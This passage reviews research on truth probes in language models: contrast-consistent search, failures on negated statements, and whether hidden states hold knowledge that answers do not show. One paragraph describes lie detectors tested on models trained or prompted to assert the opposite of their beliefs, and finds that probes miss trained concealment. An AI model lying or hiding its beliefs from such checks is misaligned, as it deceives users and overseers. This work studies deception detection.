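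The researcher takes a yes-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The model processes both texts, and the researcher saves a hidden state from each. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimizes the average of

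*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalizes it unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. The probe's final answer is "Yes" if the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ is above 0.5.

Swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ doesn't change the loss, so a probe that always picks the false answer does as well as one that always picks the true answer. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50 percent.

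Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets and left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten. The unsupervised probe was right 71.2 percent of the time, and a supervised linear probe 83.7 percent. The models' own answers were right 62.8 percent of the time, or 67.2 percent after they shifted the threshold so that each answer came up equally often. This correction therefore removes just over half of the unsupervised probe's lead over the raw answers.

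Beginning prompts with wrongly answered questions had little effect on most of the models, but it lowered the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, which is consistent with the probe detecting what the model knew rather than what it was about to write.

### A feature that satisfies the loss without being truth

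The loss does not use the right answers. In an example with invented questions and probabilities, someone adds a randomly chosen word, "Shed" or "Banana," to each question. One probe tracks the right answer and another tracks the added word.

| Question | Right answer | Added word | Truth probe: *p*⁺, *p*⁻ | Word probe: *p*⁺, *p*⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Shed | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 |
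| Is Rome in Spain? | No | Shed | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Is ice frozen water? | Yes | Banana | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 |
| Do spiders have six legs? | No | Banana | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.95 |

For both probes, the two probabilities for each question add up to one and the smaller is 0.05, so the loss is 0² + 0.05² = 0.0025. A probe that always output 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25. The truth probe gets all four questions right and the word probe gets two, but their losses are equal, so the training objective does not favor either.

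In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that, for any feature that divides the questions into two groups, some probe predicts that feature and has the lowest possible loss. The proof doesn't show that training will find this probe, or that a linear probe can express it. In the example, the probe for the added word has to reverse its output when "Yes" becomes "No", so a linear version would need a direction in the hidden states that represents the combination of the added word and the answer.

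Farquhar and colleagues tested unsupervised methods on film reviews, using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The methods classified the reviews well on ordinary prompts, but when the prompts ended in "Banana" or "Shed", their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent. Many of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the added word every time.

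A more realistic version added a character's opinion, also chosen at random, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt had stated that everyone copies Alice's answers, so her opinion was a good predictor of the text that followed. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end.

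In another test, the prompt showed Alice classifying other texts but didn't give her opinion on the text in question. She classified the other texts correctly unless they were about companies, which she got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave the wrong answer about companies, though they did relatively well on other topics. This result is harder to explain by the prompt's wording alone, and it suggests that a probe can pick up the view of a character in the text.

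The consistency rule may contribute little to the method. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most, made similar predictions when Farquhar and colleagues applied it to the differences between paired hidden states. They cite an estimate that it is 97 to 98 percent as effective as the full method. One explanation, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), is that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, and the method then finds the next most prominent one, which may or may not be knowledge.

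### Statements containing "not"

Supervised probes can also find something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for the 60-layer LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these statements were true. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on scientific facts.

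| Layer | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

For the last column, the training data included the plain versions of the test statements, along with 550 negated statements about companies. The probes still did only slightly better than guessing.

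A probe that ignored "not" and responded only to whether the other words belong together would get about 82 percent of the plain statements right and about 18 percent of the negated ones. The actual probes scored around 40 percent on the negated statements, between that 18 percent and the 50 percent expected from guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly different sentences.

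Contrast-consistent search did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann used simple statements and their negations as the pairs. The probes reached a very low loss but were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time. At the fourth layer from the end, the average probability was 0.990 for plain statements and 0.012 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect negation. Subtracting each group's average hidden state is meant to prevent this, but these probes had a nonlinear layer, which can use other differences between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes with various other settings.

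They doubt that better data would solve the problem. To label statements reliably, researchers have to choose uncontroversial ones, and on those "true" nearly coincides with "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". Removing the labels doesn't help, because such properties are consistent too. For any statement *x* and property *P*,

Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*) = 1

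so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can satisfy the consistency rule perfectly.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, also criticize the assumptions behind existing truth probes. They propose a probe with more than two classes, so that it doesn't have to label every statement true or false.

### Whether the model or the layer was to blame

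Bao and colleagues attribute probes' failure on negated statements to the models, not the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But a probe with an AUC just above 0.5 could still be wrong about many negated statements.

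The choice of layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind. But on negated sentences, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above every true one. The probes at the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

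Poulis and colleagues explain this with two directions. True and false statements swap sides along the first when a sentence contains "not", but keep their sides along the second, which is therefore more stable. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and the stable one for about 10 percent. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33 percent, and in later layers the stable direction dominated. Bao and colleagues took their hidden states from layer 12 or 13 of the Llama-3.1-8B models, close to this crossover, so some of what they attribute to model size may come from the layer.

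A poor choice of layer doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they used late layers, where Poulis and colleagues would expect a stable direction. Levinstein and Herrmann also used an older model and more varied training statements. Poulis and colleagues found that instructing the model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the direction a probe finds.

### What a correlate of truth still shows

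In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman accepts that a probe may detect some correlate of truth but argues that it can still be useful. If the correlate helps predict whether a statement is true, a hidden state that carries information about the correlate also carries information about truth. He compares this to cells in the brain's first visual area. They respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain uses their activity as information about objects. He adds that if every probe fails, this is strong but not conclusive evidence that neither truth nor the correlate is there.

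This is correct but incomplete, because how much information a correlate carries depends on the statements. Suppose a feature matches truth perfectly on plain statements and is exactly reversed on negated ones. In an equal mixture of the two, it will be right half the time, so by itself it carries no information about truth. Together with another feature that marks negation, it determines the truth of every statement. A linear probe can't combine two features in this way. Levinstein and Herrmann's multilayer probes could have done so in principle, but when tested on facts they had only 550 negated statements to learn from, all about companies. LLaMA's hidden states may therefore have held full information about the truth of these statements even though the probes failed.

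Information about truth doesn't amount to a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's tips. These forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them and would bet against them. They fail Harding's criterion for representation because the uncle doesn't use them, and a probe's output may likewise fail because the model doesn't use it.

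### Plausible falsehoods and the model's own answers

A probe for detecting a model's mistakes has to work on the mistakes the model actually makes. Servedio and colleagues point out that Azaria and Mitchell's false statements include "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a language model is unlikely to write on its own. They built two harder tests.

For the first, they filled each template with every possible answer and measured the model's perplexity on each sentence, which is higher when the model assigns the sentence a lower probability. They kept a fact only if the true sentence's perplexity was among the lowest 10 percent, which they took as a sign that the model knew it. They then chose a false sentence whose perplexity was less than 10 percent above that of the true one. The false sentence often had the lower perplexity.

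The other test used trivia questions. The model answered each question ten times, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. Servedio and colleagues kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. They trained probes on the answers to questions from some quiz websites and tested them on answers to questions from another.

| Test statements | Training statements | Llama 2-7B | OPT-6.7B |
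|---|---|---|---|
| Random falsehoods | Random falsehoods | 83.2 | 71.9 |
| Plausible falsehoods | Random falsehoods | 74.5 | 64.8 |
| Plausible falsehoods | Plausible falsehoods | 76.9 | 64.0 |
| The model's trivia answers | The model's trivia answers | 59.4 | 58.3 |

These are percentages of correct answers at layer 16 for Llama and layer 20 for OPT. The first three rows are averages over the five topics that both sets of statements cover.

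Plausible falsehoods lowered the probe's score on Llama by 6 to 9 points, but it kept most of its ability to tell true statements from false ones. This is good evidence that the probe wasn't only detecting odd combinations of words. Sentence probability is also unlikely to explain the result, because the false sentence was often the more probable one. The results for some topics are less certain than the averages. For example, the new set for Llama has only 116 statements about animals.

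The trivia result looks much worse, and Servedio and colleagues conclude that these probes aren't adequate for checking a model's own answers in realistic settings. But they made the task especially hard by selecting questions that the model answered sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly. They reason that a model with such mixed answers has some knowledge of the fact. It might instead give similar probability to two answers, in which case the hidden states may represent neither as true. Other model-written text was less difficult. Azaria and Mitchell had also tested their probes on 245 sentences by OPT-6.7B, and when Servedio and colleagues reran that test, the AUC was 0.77 at the last layer.

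### Recalling an association or knowing a fact

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the kind of mistake matters more. A model that has learned to associate Barack Obama with Chicago may use that association to say correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there, and its internal processing is much the same in both cases. When a model knows nothing about a person, it has no association to use and may name a city at random.

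They gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 incomplete statements based on Wikidata, and it completed 3,506 correctly. To sort the errors, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. There were 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then trained separate detectors to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error, using 1,000 examples of each. The figures are AUCs.

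| What the detector uses | Llama: associated | Llama: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The page views measure only how well known the subject is and contain no information about the model or its answer. Yet they separate unassociated errors from correct answers almost as well as the hidden states do, so a high score may mean little. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, not whether the answer is true.

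This contrast follows partly from how the categories are defined. Unassociated errors depend less on the subject than the average correct answer does, and associated errors depend on it more, so the first group would be expected to be easier to detect with a probe. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but they found the same pattern when they corrupted hidden states at the subject's name and at the last token, which they hadn't used for sorting the errors. Hidden states also seem to contain some information about truth beyond recall, since the probe's 0.69 on associated errors is well above the 0.49 from the answer's probability, although it is too low for a reliable detector.

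Only 16 percent of Llama's errors were associated, so a test that mixes associated and unassociated errors will hide the problem. Associated errors are more common for subjects that people are more likely to ask about. For the best-known subjects, 14 percent of all answers were associated errors and 34 percent were unassociated errors.

Fine-tuning the model had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then declined 82 percent of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5 percent of the questions it had been getting right. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33 percent of new questions of that type.

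### When probes and answers disagree

When a probe classifies a statement as false but the model answers that it is true, the model may seem to be hiding what it believes. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this interpretation on GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It compared the models' answers with those of a linear probe and with a weighted average of the two, using the datasets BoolQ (yes-no questions), SciQ (science questions) and CREAK (true and false claims).

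| Dataset | Model | Model's answers | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was more accurate in every comparison. But if the models were concealing what they believed, there should be many cases in which the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong. These were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. Usually at least one of the two was uncertain, and the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only on CREAK did the two confidently disagree in many cases, and the probe also made many errors there. The models' own answers on CREAK were no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each dataset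 and think a better one would probably change the result.

*Cognitive Dissonance* attributes much of the probe's advantage to calibration. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70 percent. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while its own answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. A probe learns how confident to be from the labelled examples, and the model had seen none of them. In a talk on the paper, Casper calls the comparison unfair because the probe had many examples and the model had none.

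Fine-tuning GPT2-XL on correct answers made the comparison fairer. The fine-tuned model's answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. Casper says the fine-tuned model also did better than a probe trained with a contrast-consistency objective. Either kind of training may also have taught the task.

These models are small and old, and nobody had trained them to conceal anything. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 specially trained models whose written reasoning showed that they believed the opposite of what they said. On 31 other models that were only prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better the more capable the model was. On the specially trained models, both kinds of hidden-state probe and a classifier based on output probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, a judge that read the models' reasoning,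 still reached 82 percent balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. The probes' success on prompted lies was therefore a poor guide to whether they could detect a concealed belief.

### Different verdicts on the same model

Changing only a probe's training objective can change the conclusion about what a model knows. On Burns and colleagues' questions, a linear probe for GPT-J scored 78.1 percent with truth labels and 61.7 percent with the contrast-consistent loss. Labels also helped on Farquhar and colleagues' altered reviews, where supervised probes still worked well but the unsupervised probes' predictions followed the added words. The hidden states still held the information about the reviews, so an unsupervised probe's failure is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge.

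Labels did not stop a probe from learning a correlate of truth that ran through all the training statements. In that case, how accurate the probe appeared depended on the test data. One probe of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's early layers was nearly perfect until it was tested on negated sentences, which it nearly always got wrong. For Llama-3-8B, the AUC was 0.93 when the errors came from a lack of knowledge but 0.69 when they came from learned associations. A truth probe's accuracy therefore means little unless the researcher also reports what kinds of false statements it had to detect.

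## Whether hidden states hold knowledge that answers do not show

Truth probes are often more accurate than the model's answers, and some researchers conclude that models know things they do not express. But a model's output also includes token probabilities, which researchers can use to score answers the model didn't give. A probe shows hidden knowledge only if it is more accurate than the best method that uses only the output. The size of the reported gap therefore depends heavily on which output-based method researchers compare the probe with.

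### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues make the most careful case for hidden knowledge. With *S* as the score for each answer, their measure of a model's knowledge of a question is

*K* = (number of pairs in which *S*(right) > *S*(wrong)) / (number of pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

Suppose the question is where Dante was born, with one right answer and four wrong ones. Pairing the right answer with each wrong one gives four pairs. The scores in this example are invented.

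| Answer | Probability of writing it | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Florence (right) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Ravenna | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Naples | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Milan | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Output probability ranks Florence above three of the four wrong answers, so *K* is 0.75, even though the model would most often write "Rome". The classifier's score ranks Florence above all four, so *K* is 1. The relative gap is (1 − 0.75) / 0.75, or 33 percent. Because *K* compares answers to the same question, detecting which questions are easy isn't enough to raise it.

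The study's three output scores were the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True). To get P(True), the researchers showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability of "True". The internal score came from a linear classifier on the model's hidden states for the question and answer together. The classifier's training questions shared no subjects or answers with the test questions.

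About 1,700 test questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or an author. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to each question, and another language model graded them. If none was correct, the researchers added the right answer to the list.

The classifier had a higher average *K* than any output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its relative lead over the best output score was 14 percent for Llama-3-8B, 48 percent for Mistral-7B and 57 percent for Gemma-2-9B, an average of 40 percent. The best output score was always P(True). Llama's gap would have been considerably larger without P(True), so much of the knowledge that looked hidden in that model appeared in its outputs when the researchers asked a different question.

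One of the real questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. With two right answers and four wrong ones, *K* was 3/8 by the probability of writing the answer, 5/8 by P(True) and 8/8 by the classifier. The classifier ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones, but its highest score was 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", so the usual cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every answer.

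### Answers that never came up in 1,000 attempts

On 9 percent of the questions, the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier ranked that answer above every wrong one. When Gekhman and colleagues counted only those questions where the model's probability of writing the right answer was below 1 percent, the share fell to 7.2 percent.

Some of these successes could be luck. If there are *n* wrong answers, a random ranking puts the right one first one time in *n* + 1, so a success is weak evidence when the model gave only a few different wrong answers. But the classifier's training should have led it to rank these right answers lower. Its examples of right answers were mostly those to which the model assigned the highest probability, and its wrong examples came from sampling with more randomness. A classifier that had only learned which answers the model tends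 to write would have given a low rank to an answer the model never wrote.

The result is better evidence that the models can recognize an answer than that they can recall it. The researchers supplied the missing answer, and the classifier used hidden states computed from text that contained it. The result therefore doesn't show that the hidden states contain the right answer before it appears in the text. A person may similarly fail to recall an actor's name but recognize it in a list. Gekhman and colleagues compare the finding to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

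This limits how useful the knowledge is. The models answered correctly 21.2 percent of the time when they generated the most probable token at each step. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 answers raised this to 22.3 percent, and choosing the answer the classifier scored highest raised it to 23.7 percent. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the classifier's highest-scoring answer was correct 32.0 percent of the time.

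The study also does not meet its own definition, which requires the internal score to beat every possible output score, because the researchers tested only three output scores. Unlike the classifier, none of the three was trained on labelled answers, so a predictor trained to combine them would have been a fairer comparison.

Output scores can also be too low because the scoring software reads the wrong token. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a library that computes P(True) from the probability of the word "True", but on some trivia questions the model wrote the label of an option instead. A probe would look better than it should when compared with such a baseline.

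### Multiple-choice questions

In a multiple-choice test, the right answer is always in the prompt, so a model only has to recognize it. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained a linear probe to predict the correct option from the hidden state just before the model answers. Some of the results for two models are below, with each model's own accuracy in percent and the probe's gain over it in percentage points.

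| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Probe's gain | Llama-3.1-8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 65.2 | +0.2 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9 | +2.6 | 58.6 | +3.4 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 72.3 | −0.3 | 75.7 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 47.8 | +2.5 | 32.6 | +4.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8 | +21.3 | 56.7 | +19.6 |
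| BBQ (stereotypes about age) | 83.2 | +9.3 | 59.9 | +29.3 |

On four of Park and colleagues' five tests of factual knowledge, the probe's accuracy was within 0.6 points of the model's own, although they call the gap widespread. So when the options are in the prompt, the probe finds almost no factual knowledge that the answers don't show. This supports the view that Gekhman and colleagues measured recognition, which a model can express directly by answering multiple-choice questions.

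The large gaps are on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite a popular but false answer, and on BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes. In about half of the BBQ questions, the right answer is "undetermined" because the text doesn't contain the information. Llama's answer was "undetermined" in 13 to 27 percent of cases, and the probe's was in 38 to 51 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that the model's tendency to give definite answers overrides the knowledge in its hidden states.

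Another possibility is that the probe learned from its training examples how often "undetermined" is the correct answer. It still relied a good deal on the model's hidden state to locate that option and determine when to choose it. But telling the model to choose "undetermined" whenever the text doesn't settle the question might close some of the gap between the probe and the model's own answers.

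### A model that answered YES every time

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced where a model's knowledge is lost as it produces an answer. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked it to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half were invalid because of one change in meaning, such as an added "not" or two swapped nouns. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so it was right 50 percent of the time.

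A linear probe distinguished the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964. The problems had 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure missing from its training data. Compared with the model's answers, this result looks like a striking case of hidden knowledge.

But the model's output also contained most of the information. Villuri and colleagues computed the logit margin,

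*m* = raw score for YES − raw score for NO

When the model must choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever the margin *m* is above zero. The margin was above zero for every conclusion, so its answer was always YES. But the margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, and it separated them from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887 without any training. Adding the same number to every margin can change the answers but not the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

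Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 4.0 and 3.4, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.5 and 1.8. All four margins are above zero, so the model answers YES each time and is right twice. Raising the threshold from zero to 2.93 makes all four answers right. Villuri and colleagues found this threshold for the real data, where the margins of valid and invalid conclusions overlap. It raised accuracy from 50 to 81.0 percent on structures that they had not used to fit it. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid.

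Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, and accuracy rose to 81.4 percent. The conclusions stayed in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.79 between the margins before and after, so the examples seem to have mostly corrected the model's bias towards YES rather than taught it logic. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy further, to 90.2 percent, which a new threshold could not do.

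Larger models in the same family needed less correction.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy when forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy of margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| AUC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead over margin (before rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

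The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's, partly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Comparing a probe with these answers would have suggested that the larger model had more knowledge that its answers did not show, when its main problem was failing to follow the instructions.

Despite its small remaining lead at 4B, the probe is not a reliable way to correct the model. It correctly answered about 52 (63.4 percent) of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong. But its overall accuracy was only 1.8 points higher than the model's, a difference of about 22 questions out of 1,200, so it must have got about 30 questions wrong that the model got right.

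Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording of the question, the answer labels and their order in five models from three families. Across 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. With the arbitrary labels A and B, the 4B model almost perfectly reversed the two letters under one order of the options. This lowered the margin's AUC to 0.03, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

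These measurements also cast doubt on a geometric explanation by Park and colleagues. They trained a second probe to predict which option a model would choose, and compared its directions with those of the probe for the correct option. The two sets were 60 to 80 degrees apart in the middle layers and nearly at right angles in later ones, and they took this as a reason for the gap. But in Villuri and colleagues' 4B model, the direction that the output step uses to choose between YES and NO was also about 75 degrees or more from the line between the average valid and invalid states, yet it separated the two groups as well as the best probe direction did. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions can be far apart and still carry the same distinction, so a large angle alone is weak evidence that the output fails to use information in the hidden states.

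### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the probe and the margin together to diagnose why a model's answers are no better than guessing.

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Accurate ranking | Accurate ranking | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealment | Near chance | Accurate ranking | Access to hidden states |
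| Absence | Near chance | Near chance | Neither of these |

"Absence" means only that no linear probe could find the information. The researchers borrow the idea of usable information, so their diagnosis depends on which predictors they allow.

By this scheme, the 0.6B model's failure on logic is mostly miscalibration, with a little concealment. But the probe may have picked up implausibility as well as invalidity, because an invalid conclusion can also sound implausible. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. For conclusions made false by adding a negation, it reached 0.933 without premises. The premises mattered much more for conclusions in which two nouns had swapped roles, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". For these, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

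A second task removed this problem. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model has to judge a statement about where the ant ends up. The false positions were the true end points of other ants' routes, so a position alone could not show whether the statement was true. A probe given only the statement scored exactly 0.500.

The model again answered YES every time. On routes of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. Both are close to chance (0.5), which shows that the probe doesn't find a signal in every case. On routes of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

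The short routes are better evidence for concealment than Villuri and colleagues suggest in their summary, which describes most hidden knowledge as already present in the output. On the logic task, the margin's AUC was 0.387 above chance and the probe's was 0.464, so the margin captured 83 percent of the probe's advantage over guessing. On the short routes, the figures were 0.087 and 0.204, or 43 percent. So on the task that best controlled for clues in the wording, more than half of the signal was missing from the output. However, this is one result from a very small model, and the probe had labelled examples to learn from.

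### Predicting mistakes in text that a model writes

Villuri and colleagues had begun with a more common test, in which the models wrote the conclusions themselves and a probe predicted whether each conclusion was correct. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness as well as the probes did or better. When keyword matching determined correctness, the features had an AUC of 0.870 and the probes 0.856. When two language models graded the 4B model's conclusions strictly, the features reached 0.947 and the probes 0.818. The models' mistakes were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot from the text alone.

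This shows that a probe can predict mistakes well without detecting any knowledge of the right conclusion, but it doesn't rule out that the hidden states held that knowledge. The keyword labels added to the problem because they themselves partly measured how the text looked.

A more general test is to build the best possible predictor from the output, then check whether adding the hidden states improves it. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) did this for questions about computer security. The output baseline combined the answer, its form, its full text, the prompt, and confidence measures including token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. In one task, the model had to give the official code for an attack technique or software weakness, and a nonexistent code counted as a mistake. The other task was multiple choice. The figures are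 AUCs for detecting mistakes.

| Task | Model | Output baseline | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving codes | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Giving codes | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Multiple choice, with Llama's explanations | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

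Hidden states alone detected non-existent codes very well, but adding them to the baseline barely improved it. This is weak evidence about hidden knowledge because the task was too easy. A predictor given only Qwen's codes had an AUC of 0.983, which left hardly any room for improvement. The same code could occur in both the training and test data, so the predictor could learn which codes were false.

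The multiple-choice results are more informative. For both models, hidden states alone did better than the full output baseline. For Llama, the gain from hidden states fell by about a third when Li and colleagues added the model's written explanations to the baseline, but remained well above zero. When they left out the confidence measures, the gain grew, although the combined predictor became less accurate. A large gain from hidden states may therefore only mean that the baseline is poor.

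Even the remaining gain may not come from knowledge of the answer. The baseline represented text by counting words and groups of letters, which is a crude way to judge how hard a question is. Hidden states represent the question much more richly, so a classifier might use them to recognize hard questions.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested this explanation on a 2.6B-parameter model that runs each token through its layers four times. The model was given logic puzzles, and a probe predicted whether it would succeed from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. The probe had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in those tokens. On a second set of questions, however, confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe.

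To rule out question difficulty as the explanation, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74 percent of pairs, so it was detecting more than difficulty, though there were only 73 pairs. However, a second language model, fine-tuned to predict success from the same 48 tokens of text, did about as well. A capable enough model could therefore get much of the information from the text of the reasoning, but an output baseline made of word counts would have missed it.

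### How much of a probe's signal is confidence

Small models may refuse a question they can't answer, or they may confidently make something up. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared probes of the hidden states before the first word of the answer with predictors that saw only the question and features such as its length, subject and expected difficulty. In predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, the probe added at most about 3 points of accuracy on Kazei's own set of questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, it added 21 to 25 points on two standard trivia tests. The Llama probe kept about 81 percent of its lead over always giving the more common label when Kazei tested it on a different question set from the one it was trained on.

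These gains show that Llama's hidden states contain information about success that isn't obvious from the question, but not that the information is missing from its output, because the baselines didn't include the model's answer or its probabilities. The same problem affects another of Kazei's findings, that a probe could tell refusals from made-up answers before the model wrote anything. In the last layer, the hidden state is one calculation away from the probabilities of the first word, and many of Qwen's refusals began with "As", so a probe there may only be predicting how the answer will begin.

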